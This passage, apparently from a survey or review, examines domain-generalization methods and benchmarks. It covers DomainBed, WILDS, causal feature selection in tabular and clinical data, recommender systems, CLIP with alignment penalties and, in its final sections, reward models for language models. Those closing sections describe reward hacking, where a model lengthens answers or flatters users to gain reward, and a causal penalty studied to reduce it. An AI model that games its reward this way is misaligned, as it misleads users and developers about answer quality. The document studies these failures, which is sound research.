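The DomainBed figures allow a partial check of the 2025 method of Vuong and colleagues, which aligns inputs with similar predictions. On VLCS, they report 76.4% for their method and 78.6% for DANN. The DANN figure matches its training-domain result in the table of Chevalley and colleagues. If Vuong and colleagues took their baselines from that table, ERM, at 77.5%, also outperforms their method.

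The recent gains are largest on datasets with a strong spurious feature. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that its method beats ERM by 38.9 points on Waterbirds, where the spurious feature is the background, by 49.5 on CelebA, where it is gender, and by 6.6 on Colored MNIST. The method adapts to the target domain using a few unlabelled inputs, so these figures are not comparable with DomainBed's averages. It does not try to align the marginal distributions of different domains.

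### Do these benchmarks contain the relevant shifts?

The weak results have led some researchers to question the benchmarks instead of the methods. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that in many popular datasets, spurious correlations do not change enough to hurt a model that relies on them. Removing the spurious features then brings no benefit, and ERM performs better because it uses all the predictive features, including the spurious ones.

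On most benchmarks, the models that do best in their training domains also do best in new ones. A plot of many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on new domains shows points close to a rising line, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen and colleagues use this pattern to assess whether a benchmark's shift reveals reliance on spurious features. They derive conditions under which it does, and show that a strong rising line should not appear when those conditions hold.

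Suppose that shape predicts the label correctly in 75% of images in every domain, while colour does so in 90% of training images and a fraction $p$ of test images. If a model uses colour on a random fraction $r$ of images and shape on the rest, its accuracy is $0.75+0.15\,r$ in training and $0.75+(p-0.75)\,r$ in the test domain. As $r$ varies, test accuracy changes by $(p-0.75)/0.15$ points for each one-point increase in training accuracy.

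| Colour correct in test domain | Accuracy with shape only | Accuracy with colour only | Slope of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 75% | 85% | +0.67 |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 10% | 75% | 10% | −4.33 |

In the top row, colour is unstable but still useful for prediction. A method that removed it would score ten points lower and appear to fail, even though it had worked exactly as expected in theory. Removing colour improves the benchmark score only when colour is less reliable than shape.

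Real models also differ in ways unrelated to colour. A larger network may recognize shapes better in every domain, which pushes the points towards a rising line even if relying on colour does some harm. The line is therefore good evidence that spurious features are not the main source of differences between models, but weaker evidence that they are harmless.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a related point about pooled test data in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. In the example above, suppose colour is correct for 90% of the images in nine tenths of the test set and for 10% of the images in the rest. Colour is then correct for 82% of all test images. The slope is +0.47 across the whole test set but −4.33 in the tenth where colour is usually wrong. Their method, OODSelect, searches for such subsets and finds them in widely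 used benchmarks. Such a search could in principle collect images that the better models get wrong by chance, so the significance of the finding depends largely on their further claim that the subsets are semantically coherent, meaning that their images have something recognizable in common.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who designed DomainBed, raised part of this objection themselves in 2020. They noted that, outside Colored MNIST, the domain probably carries no information about how images relate to labels. They also doubted whether the tasks were realistic, since anyone who wants to classify cartoons could label a few cartoons. In contrast, *NICO++* (2023), a later image benchmark, measures how much the inputs and the labelling rule change between domains, and presents its large change in inputs and small change in the rule as advantages. Such a dataset tests whether a model copes with unfamiliar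 images, but it provides little evidence about features whose link to the label reverses.

The objection is a stronger defense of some methods than of others. IRM targets changes in the relationship between features and label, so a benchmark without such changes cannot show whether it works. CAD's theory covers inputs that are new in the target domain, such as sketches or cartoons absent from training. CausIRL's graph assumes that the domain changes style but not class proportions, which matches at least the intended difference between photographs and sketches. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet are therefore reasonable tests of whether the CAD and CausIRL penalties help, even if the datasets do not satisfy every assumption. Rejecting these benchmarks would also mean discounting the small gains that CAD and CausIRL show on them.

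A better-suited dataset does not guarantee success either. With training-domain selection, the alignment penalties did no better than ERM on Colored MNIST, even though the correlation between colour and label reverses there. On Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* found that most existing methods generalized poorly and that some did worse than ERM. It criticizes DANN and a version of MMD in particular, because matching marginal distributions can align backgrounds or colours instead of the features that determine the class. Its own method's large gains show that existing methods left plenty of room for improvement. The criticism also applies to CausIRL, which enforces the same marginal condition as DANN and MMD.

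The objection does show that an average over DomainBed is not enough to determine whether removing spurious features is worthwhile. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates the risk of relying on such features with a model that learns to recognize cows by the grass around them, and quotes Salaudeen as saying that some critical uses need models that resist such errors. The later abstract of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends building datasets around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which abruptly change a correlation without anyone designing the change to suit a method.

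## Evidence from data collected in the field

The ten WILDS datasets contain shifts that many users need a model to handle, such as slides from a new hospital or pictures from a new wildlife camera. Few users, by contrast, need a model trained on cartoons to classify photographs. Koh and colleagues chose the datasets with experts from each field, using three criteria: the shift had to substantially lower the accuracy of standard training, it had to reflect a real use, and the training data had to come from several labelled domains, so that a method could in principle learn what varies between them. The number of domains ranges from five hospitals to 120,084 molecular scaffolds, the core structures by which the molecules are grouped.

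Koh and colleagues also examined shifts that hardly affected accuracy, such as driving scenes from new places and Yelp reviews by new users, but left them out of WILDS because of the first criterion. Results on WILDS therefore indicate whether a method helps when ERM does badly, but not how often that happens.

### CausIRL on tumour slides and cell images

Chevalley and colleagues tested CausIRL on two WILDS datasets, Camelyon17 (the tumour-slide task) and RxRx1. RxRx1 consists of microscope images of cells, and the model has to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received. Its domains are 51 experimental batches, and cells often look different between batches for reasons unrelated to the treatment. The table gives percentage accuracy in new domains. Group DRO minimizes the loss in the worst training domain.

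| Method | Camelyon17 | RxRx1 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 29.9 ± 0.4 |
| Group DRO | 68.4 ± 7.3 | 23.0 ± 0.3 |
| MMD | 64.6 ± 10.5 | 28.2 ± 0.2 |
| IRM | 64.2 ± 8.1 | 9.9 ± 1.4 |
| CausIRL with MMD | 63.4 ± 11.2 | 28.9 ± 0.1 |
| CausIRL with CORAL | 62.7 ± 9.4 | 29.0 ± 0.2 |
| CORAL | 59.5 ± 7.7 | 28.4 ± 0.3 |

ERM has the highest score on both datasets, as Chevalley and colleagues acknowledge, but on Camelyon17 the uncertainties are about as large as the gaps. CausIRL with CORAL trails ERM there by 7.6 points. If the ± values are standard deviations over ten training runs, the standard error of this difference is $\sqrt{(6.4^2+9.4^2)/10}\approx3.6$ points, about half the gap. With only three runs, it would be 6.6 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. The scores make a large advantage for CausIRL unlikely, but they do not show that it performs worse than ERM.

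They also do not show whether random mixtures are better than pairwise distances. CausIRL scores 3.2 points higher than pairwise CORAL but 1.2 points lower than pairwise MMD, and both differences are well within the noise. Chevalley and colleagues also changed the training batches to 60 patches from three hospitals for this dataset. If a baseline used different batches, that could explain part of the difference.

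The RxRx1 scores vary much less. ERM leads both versions of CausIRL by about one point, and CausIRL leads the pairwise versions by 0.6 and 0.7 points. Chevalley and colleagues used the hyperparameters that WILDS provides for CORAL. At the same $\lambda$, CausIRL's expected penalty is at most about a fifth of the pairwise one, as calculated earlier. We would therefore expect CausIRL to score between ERM, which has no penalty, and the pairwise versions if alignment hurts on this dataset and CausIRL simply applies less of it.

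ERM also beat both versions of CausIRL on Camelyon17 patches in the pathology comparison by Zamanitajeddin and colleagues, although the dataset should suit CausIRL, since its class proportions are equal and staining accounts for most of the variation between hospitals. The errors in that comparison were at most 0.6 points, so the wide spread in the WILDS results is not inherent in the slides. It probably comes from the training setup and the choice of a single test hospital.

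### Causal features against all features

An image encoder has to find the causal factors before it can keep them, so a failure on images may only mean that it did not find them. Tables of personal data avoid this problem. Each column has a name, such as age or income, and medical or social research often indicates whether it affects the outcome. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used 16 such prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They sorted the features into overlapping groups:

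- Causal features almost certainly affect the label, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue.
- Arguably causal features include all of these, plus features that plausibly affect the label or that both affect it and respond to it.
- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the label and not causes of it.

For a diabetes diagnosis, sex, education, marital status and former smoking counted as causal. Obesity, diet and current smoking were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis also leads people to change their habits. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

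Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model on each set of features, tried 50 hyperparameter settings for each kind, and chose among them by training-domain selection. In all 16 tasks, models with all features had the highest accuracy, within the error bars, both in the training domains and in the new one. In seven tasks, accuracy also fell significantly less between domains with all features than with causal features. It fell less with causal features only in predicting hospital deaths, where the model simply predicted the more common outcome.

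The strict causal set is a weak basis for comparison, however. For hospital deaths it contained 5 of 7,491 features, and in seven of the 16 tasks the models that used it predicted little more than the majority class. The arguably causal set, with 1,445 features for hospital deaths, is a fairer test. Models that used it did better than those that used the strict set, but they did not beat models that used all features in any task. In 15 tasks, the two sets of models had indistinguishable losses of accuracy between domains.

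In the five tasks with anti-causal features, those features alone predicted the label no better than a constant, even in the training domains. Surprisingly, adding them to the causal features still improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. This fits Jiang and Veitch's argument that effects of the label can be worth keeping.

Nastl and Hardt also trained CausIRL, IRM, V-REx and two other causal methods on all the features in the eight tasks that had at least two sufficiently large training domains. None of these methods did better than standard models restricted to arguably causal features. In five of the eight tasks, CausIRL's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of models restricted to one of the two causal feature sets. CausIRL may have found a similar representation on its own, or it may just have predicted poorly. Accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

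Because some features may have been misclassified, Nastl and Hardt also tested 500 random subsets of the features for each of 14 tasks. Almost none performed significantly better than the full set. The exceptions were all in one task, predicting whether a student at a new school will solve a problem. Those subsets all left out the skill that the problem tests, which is one of the clearest causes in the study.

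### Worst-case guarantees and mild shifts

These results do not refute the theory, as Nastl and Hardt point out. The theorem they discuss concerns the worst case. If $f_c$ is the predictor that uses the true causal relationship, then

$$\sup_{Q}R_Q(f_c)=\min_f\,\sup_{Q}R_Q(f),$$

where $Q$ ranges over all distributions that interventions on the features can produce, however strong. The theorem requires that the features include every cause of the label and that the label's own mechanism stays the same. Even then, another predictor can do much better under a mild shift.

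How strong the shift must be is easy to calculate in a simple case. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, simulated data in which a causal feature $x$ has a fixed effect and the effect of other features changes with a factor $s$. With a single other feature $r$, the equation is

$$y=ax+s\,b\,r+\text{noise}.$$

Suppose that $b=1$, that $s=1$ in training, and that $x$, $r$ and the noise are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected squared error in the new domain is then $1+s^2$ for a model trained on $x$ alone and $1+(1-s)^2$ for a model trained on both features.

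| $s$ in the new domain | Error with $x$ only | Error with both features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 (reversed) | 2 | 5 |

Dropping $r$ helps only if its effect shrinks by more than half. Machlanski and colleagues call $r$ non-causal, but it helps to produce $y$ in this equation, so it is strictly an unstable cause. The example therefore supports using stable features, and supports using causal features only to the extent that they are stable.

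Machlanski and colleagues re-examined the prediction of income, public health coverage and voting, three tasks with real data in which causal features had done especially badly. In Nastl and Hardt's plots of the concept shift in each feature, many of the features with the largest shifts were ones they had labelled causal, such as race and place of birth for income, while many non-causal features hardly shifted. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels were wrong or unmeasured variables affected both the features and the outcome.

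This explains the results well, but it is little help in choosing features for a new domain. Testing stability requires labelled data from several domains, and only half of the 16 tasks have enough. A true cause can also look unstable when examined alone. For example, if age and disability both affect health coverage, and the association between age and disability differs from state to state, then the link between age and coverage differs too, even if the full mechanism is the same everywhere.

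Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the success of ERM and of models with all features to hidden confounding. If an unrecorded variable U affects both the features and the label, and its distribution differs between domains, then $P(X)$, $P(Y)$, $P(X\mid Y)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$ can all change at once, which violates the assumptions behind most invariance penalties. $P(X,Y\mid U)$ stays fixed, but nobody can use it directly because U was not recorded. A feature that does not cause the label can still carry information about U, which would explain why additional features help.

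In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the label rises with the feature inside every domain, but domains with higher feature values have lower labels. Linear regression on the pooled data gets the direction of the within-domain relationship wrong, and IRM, V-REx and Group DRO behave similarly. Giving the model summary statistics for each domain, such as the mean of the feature, corrects the direction. Adding a proxy for U reduces the error further. This approach makes predictions depend on the domain, which alignment penalties are designed to prevent. It also requires a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new domain, so it is closer to domain adaptation than to domain generalization.

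Accuracy on the worst domain would test a worst-case guarantee better than average accuracy does. The two can differ widely. On the satellite images in WILDS, a standard model identified land use correctly in 55.3% of images from the Americas but only 32.8% from Africa. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), a method based on conditional independence had competitive average accuracy and the best worst-domain accuracy of all methods compared. This is what we would expect if the method had learned stable features, though the comparison comes from its inventors.

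The guarantee covers the worst possible intervention, while a benchmark includes only a few observed domains, and even the worst of these is milder. Benchmark results therefore cannot refute the guarantee. But anyone who expects only shifts like those in the 16 tabular tasks would lose accuracy by choosing a causal method, in return for protection they are unlikely to need.

### Clinical predictions across hospitals and over time

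An appendix to *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* describes two clinical problems where Nastl and Hardt expect causal modelling to be more useful. In the first, Cooper and colleagues (1997) predicted deaths from pneumonia using inpatient records from 78 hospitals in 23 US states, to find low-risk patients who could be treated at home. Caruana and colleagues (2015) pointed out that hospitals routinely sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their risk of death below that of other patients. A model trained on these records associates asthma with low risk, which may be badly wrong for a patient treated at home.

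An invariance penalty would probably not detect this error. If all the hospitals follow the same policy, the misleading link between asthma and survival is equally strong in all of them, so comparing hospitals would not expose it. The treatment changes at deployment. Detecting the error requires knowing that treatment lies between asthma and survival, and that knowledge comes from clinicians rather than domain labels.

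The second problem is a shift over time. Nestor and colleagues (2019) trained models to predict hospital deaths on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. In 2008 the hospital changed its information system, which altered how staff recorded measurements. Models trained on the raw data became much less accurate, but models remained surprisingly accurate when experts had first merged different measurements of the same bodily quantity into one clinical concept. Nastl and Hardt suggest that this supports causal modelling if the concepts reflect causal relationships. The evidence is indirect, because the experts removed the recording differences by hand and training used no penalty. The merging resembles stain augmentation in this respect.

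Another possible benefit is that the most influential features are more consistent between studies. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) treats 33 clinical studies of heart failure from the MAGGIC collection as domains. It compares logistic regression with DIRM, a method designed for hidden confounding, by training both on 100 random pairs of studies and recording the ten most influential features from each run. About six features recurred in 80 of the 100 runs with DIRM, and about four with logistic regression. This consistency is useful to researchers who want to know which features are important, but it does not show that DIRM predicts better in a new study.

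For models with named predictors, the purpose of the prediction limits which causal rules make sense for choosing predictors. Piccininni (2020) proposed using only the direct causes of the outcome, as identified in a graph drawn in advance. According to *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability of clinical prediction models* (2024), this is suitable for prognosis, where risk factors precede the disease, but not for diagnosis, where doctors rely on symptoms that the disease causes. The review also describes work by Lemmon and colleagues, who selected the outcome's Markov blanket, which includes direct effects as well as causes and so can retain symptoms.

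### Recommender systems with simulated users

The label in a recommender system is a person's choice, which depends on what that person believes. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Feder, Horowitz et al., 2022) therefore bases the causal graph on the user's beliefs. Suppose a shopper wants a vintage coat but cannot see when it was made. She has to guess, and her guess depends on how much she suspects that shop of selling modern copies. Her choice then depends on the shop as well as the coat's description, so a model trained on a few shops can learn associations that fail in another.

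Feder and colleagues distinguish causal users, who believe that an item's description determines its value, from anti-causal users, who believe the reverse. Following the theory of Veitch and colleagues, they apply a marginal CORAL or MMD penalty for causal users and a class-conditional one for anti-causal users. Their experiments combine real and simulated data to different degrees.

| Experiment | Real part | Simulated part |
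|---|---|---|
| Beer | about 2.9 million reviews from 2000 to 2011, with beer and user features | users' choices and their link to yearly fashions in beer |
| Clothing | images of about 44,000 products | red or green colouring, users' choices and the link between them |
| Believers and skeptics | none | everything |

In the beer experiment, Feder and colleagues treated each year as a domain, simulated causal users, and trained models on past years to predict the next. When fashions changed sharply, accuracy stayed stable with the marginal penalty but fell steeply with the class-conditional penalty and with plain training. The marginal penalty did not perform best in 2006 and 2008, when the simulated fashions resembled those in the training data.

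The clothing experiment used anti-causal users. Colour agreed with the user's choice in 80% of the training examples and in 10% to 80% of the test examples. The class-conditional penalty did best whenever the correlation in the test data differed from the one in training. The marginal penalty and plain training failed badly once agreement fell below 50%, which reversed the correlation.

The fully synthetic experiment divides anti-causal users into two groups by a further belief. Believers think that a recommendation follows from the item's attributes, whereas skeptics think that the platform chooses which attributes to show to justify the recommendation. Without a penalty, accuracy for skeptics was 78.0% in the training domains and 50.0% in the new one. A class-conditional penalty raised accuracy in the new domain to 75.6% when the model was trained on skeptics alone, but only to 64.6% when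 it was trained on both groups. The right penalty can therefore still give a poor result if a single model is used for people with different beliefs. Separate models remained better than plain training on the pooled data even when misclassified users made up a quarter of each group.

Feder and colleagues did not measure real users' beliefs in any of these experiments. They generated choices from a graph and found that the penalty matching this graph worked best. Although the reviews and images were real, the gains are therefore closer to those on Colored MNIST than to a success on field data. A platform would first have to find out which kind of user it has, using the controlled experiments or independence tests that Feder and colleagues suggest, or make a reasonable guess.

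### What separates the gains from the losses

The number of domains alone does not explain the difference. RxRx1 has ten times as many domains as Camelyon17, and the penalties performed worse than ERM on both. More domains can also make some comparisons harder. RxRx1 has 125,510 images for 51 batches and 1,139 treatments, or about two images per treatment in each batch, so a class-conditional penalty such as CondCAD has very little to compare.

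The strength of the spurious association and how much it changes explain more of the results. In the beer and clothing experiments, the penalties helped most where a strong association disappeared or reversed, and little or not at all in domains that resembled the training data. In the tabular tasks that Machlanski and colleagues examined, many non-causal features hardly changed, so removing them discarded useful information.

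Label shift may have contributed to CausIRL's poor results on tabular data. For example, the share of people who receive food stamps can differ between states because the eligibility rules differ, and a marginal penalty then discourages accurate predictions. Label shift cannot explain the result on Camelyon17, where the class proportions are equal.

The studies differ most clearly in what the researchers knew about the causal graph. Feder and colleagues knew which penalty was right because they had generated the choices themselves. Nastl and Hardt could draw on published research about each feature, but that research could not rule out causes missing from the tables. The merged clinical measurements did hold up in real records, and the experts who merged them needed to know only which entries measured the same thing.

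## Pretrained vision models and language-model reward models

Most of the image networks discussed so far were pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Larger collections, with hundreds of millions of web images, probably also include sketches, cartoons and product pictures like those in PACS and Office-Home. CAD's theory implies that pretraining on such collections should help, because the encoder needs information about the target domain. It may also reduce the benefit of adding a penalty.

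### CAD on top of CLIP

In 2022, Ruan and colleagues tested their penalty on CLIP, whose training on images and captions comes close to the domain-agnostic pairing that their theory requires. They kept CLIP's weights fixed and trained a small network with one hidden layer on its output, using the prediction loss plus the CondCAD penalty. They fitted a linear classifier to the small network's output in the training domains and tested it in the held-out domain. They chose among ten hyperparameter settings by oracle selection and averaged over five random seeds.

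CLIP S is a modified ResNet-50, and CLIP L is a larger network of a different type, a vision transformer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, ordinary ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 86.7 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 41.3 | 65.0 |
| CLIP S, frozen | 81.1 | 90.3 | 70.6 | 29.6 | 47.7 | 63.9 |
| CLIP S, small network without penalty | 81.3 | 91.2 | 70.6 | 36.4 | 46.8 | 65.3 |
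| CLIP S, small network with CondCAD | 82.3 | 92.0 | 71.9 | 36.2 | 48.8 | 66.2 |
| CLIP L, frozen | 80.7 | 93.7 | 79.6 | 36.9 | 52.8 | 68.7 |
| CLIP L, small network with CondCAD | 81.6 | 94.9 | 80.0 | 40.6 | 53.7 | 70.2 |

Adding the CondCAD penalty to CLIP S plus the small network raised average accuracy by about one point, almost four times the standard error of the difference if the errors on the five datasets are independent. The gains on Office-Home and DomainNet are much larger than the noise, those on VLCS and PACS are less certain, and there is no gain on Terra Incognita. On DomainNet, the small network without the penalty did worse than frozen CLIP, so almost half of the two-point gain there only recovers accuracy lost in the extra training.

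The penalized model also had one more setting to tune, $\lambda$. Ruan and colleagues chose it on PACS and reused that value on the other datasets except DomainNet, where they chose it again. Office-Home provides the cleanest evidence of a benefit because its $\lambda$ came from another dataset. For CLIP L, the comparison does not include a small network trained without the penalty, so the 1.4-point gain over the frozen model combines the effects of the penalty and the extra training. About half of this gain comes from Terra Incognita, where the extra training alone raised CLIP S by 6.8 points.

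Pretraining mattered more than the penalty on every dataset except Terra Incognita. On the other four, ERM averaged 68.0%, frozen CLIP S 72.4% and frozen CLIP L 76.7%, and the penalty added 1.3 points to CLIP S. Data from the target domain mattered even more. CLIP L with CondCAD averaged 82.7% when Ruan and colleagues trained the small network on all domains, including the target.

### Results without oracle selection

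Ruan and colleagues also report results with training-domain selection, the rule a real user could follow. The table gives averages over the five datasets.

| Model | Oracle | Training-domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, ordinary ResNet-50 | 65.0 | 63.3 |
| CAD, same ResNet-50 trained end to end | 65.5 | 63.8 |
| CLIP S, frozen | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| CLIP S, small network without penalty | 65.3 | 63.4 |
| CLIP S, small network with CondCAD | 66.2 | 63.5 |
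| CLIP L, frozen | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| CLIP L, small network with CondCAD | 70.2 | 68.6 |

The penalty's advantage on CLIP S shrinks from one point to 0.1, and frozen CLIP S does slightly better than either version with the small network. Ruan and colleagues explain that selecting models by accuracy in the training domains favours those that fit these domains too closely, which also hides the penalty's effect. This explanation is plausible, but a user without labels from the target domain faces the same problem. For CLIP L, most of the remaining 0.4 points comes from DomainNet, where the standard errors are above one point.

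The ResNet-50 trained end to end beats ERM by half a point under both selection rules, but its $\lambda$ was so small that the penalty probably did not cause the improvement. With training-domain selection, CORAL averages 64.6% on the same five datasets, which is higher than CAD's average.

In another experiment, Ruan and colleagues asked whether a penalty during pretraining would have made CLIP more robust. They could not retrain CLIP, so they trained an additional network on top of CLIP L with 400 million public image-caption pairs. They used the entropy penalty, which needs no domain labels. They then trained a linear classifier on ImageNet and tested it on seven datasets with natural shifts, such as sketches and video frames. Mean accuracy was 51.3% with the penalty and 50.0% without it, but the original CLIP L reached 52.6%. The penalty recovered about half of the accuracy lost in the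 additional training. Ruan and colleagues attribute that loss partly to the quality of the public data.

### Did CLIP's training data cover the test domains?

CLIP's advantage varies widely between datasets. Frozen CLIP L beats ERM by 13.2 points on Office-Home, 11.5 on DomainNet, 7.0 on PACS and 3.1 on VLCS, but trails it by 16.1 on Terra Incognita. Ruan and colleagues suspect that CLIP's training data contain few pictures from wildlife cameras. If so, CLIP does well where its pretraining covered the test domain, and PACS or DomainNet no longer test prediction in an unseen domain.

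The low score on Terra Incognita has other possible explanations, however. CLIP's weights stayed fixed, whereas ERM adapted the whole ResNet-50 to wildlife camera pictures. In *Learning Invariant Causal Mechanism from Vision-Language Models*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers on frozen CLIP embeddings and reached 60.2% at new camera locations, compared with 36.9% for Ruan and colleagues and 53.0% for ERM. A different CLIP network or way of fitting the classifier could explain the gap between the two CLIP results.

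When Song and colleagues trained the classifier at the test location itself, accuracy rose to 83.0%. CLIP's embeddings therefore contain much of the information needed to tell the animals apart, and the difficulty is largely in transferring a classifier from one location to another. However, some of the 83.0% may come from backgrounds that correlate with certain species at a given camera. Determining how much pretraining coverage matters would require pretraining the same network with and without wildlife-camera images.

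DINO, a network pretrained on altered copies of images instead of captions, averaged only 52.4% with CondCAD and oracle selection. Ruan and colleagues take this as evidence that captions serve as domain-agnostic partners for images. But DINO was also pretrained on ImageNet, which has far fewer images and styles than CLIP's pretraining data, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of captions from that of coverage.

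### Projecting out the factors that vary

Fine-tuning CLIP on some classes can reduce its accuracy on others, an effect that DomainBed does not measure. CLIP can classify images without labelled examples by comparing each image with a short description of each class. On Terra Incognita, this zero-shot method scored 33.9% on one group of classes and 34.5% on another. Song and colleagues then fine-tuned the image encoder on the first group, using pictures from locations other than the test locations. Accuracy rose to 63.6% on the first group but fell to 24.6% on the second.

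Song and colleagues' method, CLIP-ICM, leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. They assume that an image results from invariant factors, such as an animal's shape, and variant factors, such as the lighting. They prove that, under their assumptions, a linear map can recover the invariant factors from CLIP's embedding. They estimate this map from interventional data, which they make from images or text.

Such data help, for example, when the embedding is a linear mixture of the factors. If two images show the same animal in different light, the difference between their embeddings then depends only on the variant factors. With enough such pairs, a projection that maps every difference to zero removes the influence of lighting. The same-object pairs of Mahajan and colleagues favour $x_1-x_2$ over $x_1$ for the same reason. The method applies the same projection to images and class descriptions, so zero-shot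 classification remains possible.

Song and colleagues report that CLIP-ICM improves significantly over CLIP on DomainBed and on variants of ImageNet. A demanding test would compare it with weight averaging as well as with linear classifiers and ordinary fine-tuning, because weight averaging has also raised accuracy on Terra Incognita without causal assumptions. Like stain augmentation and CIRL, CLIP-ICM depends on the assumption that its changes to the data, here images or texts, leave the invariant factors unchanged.

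### Reward models and the shift that training creates

Researchers have since applied the same ideas to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$ and ask people which is better. The reward model $r$ learns to give the preferred answer $y_w$ a higher score than the rejected answer $y_l$, usually with the Bradley-Terry model:

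$$P(y_w\text{ preferred})=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

This training creates a distribution shift. Longer answers may tend to win the human comparisons because they contain more, but a language model can lengthen an answer without adding anything useful, which breaks the association between length and quality. Gaining reward this way without giving better answers is called reward hacking. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) links it to causal misidentification, in which a model is accurate on its training distribution but fails elsewhere because it has not identified the causal structure.

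According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models have favoured longer answers regardless of content since this training method was first used. Flattery is a similar problem. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that mirror the user's views, and reinforcement learning amplifies this tendency because agreement reliably earns reward.

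### An MMD penalty on the reward

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply the counterfactual invariance of Veitch and colleagues to this problem. Let S be a spurious attribute, such as length. In their graph, S affects part of the prompt-answer pair and also has an arrow directly to the human label, because annotators may favour length for its own sake. The part of the pair that S does not affect is independent of S. A reward that depends only on this part must therefore satisfy

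$$r(x,y)\perp S.$$

To enforce this necessary condition, Wang and colleagues sort the answers into $M$ bins by the value of S and add an MMD penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))\big]+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\text{MMD}\big(P_m(r),P_{m'}(r)\big),$$

where $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$. The bins take the place of domains, and the penalty is a form of marginal alignment. A conditional version applies it separately to preferred and rejected answers. Up to 30 bins for length give 435 pairs to compare, a number that CausIRL's random mixtures would reduce to one.

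The marginal version can penalize a correct model, as it can when hospitals differ in their share of tumours. If longer answers are more often correct, it discourages a reward that measures only correctness.

### Four tests of the causal reward model

To test for flattery, Wang and colleagues put the phrase "Yes, you are right." at the start of the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and the rejected answer in 20%. Answers with the phrase are therefore preferred 80% of the time, and those without it 20%. A reward that perfectly separates preferred from rejected answers then violates the marginal condition but satisfies the conditional one. After reinforcement learning, Llama-3 8B always used the phrase on 92.67% of prompts with a plain reward model, 62.64% with the marginal penalty and 19.78% with the conditional penalty, which agrees with the theory.

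"Always" here means in all 50 sampled answers to a prompt, which makes the size of the effect hard to judge. A model that used the phrase in 49 of 50 answers to every prompt would score zero. If every answer had the same chance of containing the phrase, a score of 92.67% would correspond to a chance of 99.8%, and a score of 19.78% to a chance of 96.8%. But the true reduction could be much larger, because a model that never used the phrase on the remaining prompts could get the same score.

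The experiment also does not show that the penalty stops a model from agreeing with false claims, because the user in each prompt suggests the correct answer and expresses doubt, so "Yes, you are right." is true. It shows only that the penalty weakens a link between a stock phrase and reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes an evaluation of twelve models in which sycophancy consisted of several linguistic and emotional biases, which a penalty on one phrase might miss.

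In the length test, Wang and colleagues compared 60 models trained with the conditional penalty to 56 trained with a plain reward model and various direct length penalties. At comparable lengths, the causal reward models generally gave higher win rates against the starting model. The baseline is stronger here than in the flattery test, because a direct length penalty is the obvious alternative and was tuned about as much.

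The third test used reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon, each to be labelled "positive" or "negative". Wang and colleagues filtered the data so that all positive reviews mentioned a particular concept, such as food. They then measured accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept and how much its presence shifted predictions towards one label. The table averages both measures over three concepts per dataset, ignoring the direction of the bias.

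| Dataset | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, marginal | Accuracy, conditional | Bias, plain | Bias, marginal | Bias, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1 | 97.7 | 98.6 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9 | 88.0 | 57.6 | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon | 67.0 | 65.3 | 82.4 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The conditional penalty gives the lowest average bias on all three datasets, plausibly because it detects some shortcuts that the marginal penalty misses. Suppose a reward model treats "positive" as correct whenever a review mentions food, and "negative" as correct otherwise. Every review then yields one high and one low reward, so the marginal penalty misses the shortcut because the overall distribution of rewards is the same with and without food. The conditional penalty detects it because, among preferred answers alone, the shortcut gives low rewards on negative reviews that mention food.

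On IMDB, however, the conditional penalty reduced accuracy to 57.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing on two balanced classes. A model with near-chance accuracy shows little bias anyway, so the lower bias on IMDB doesn't show that the penalty worked. The plain models' accuracy of about 70% is also low for a task as easy as recognizing positive reviews, so some of the large gains on Yelp may come from unstable or poor training of the baseline.

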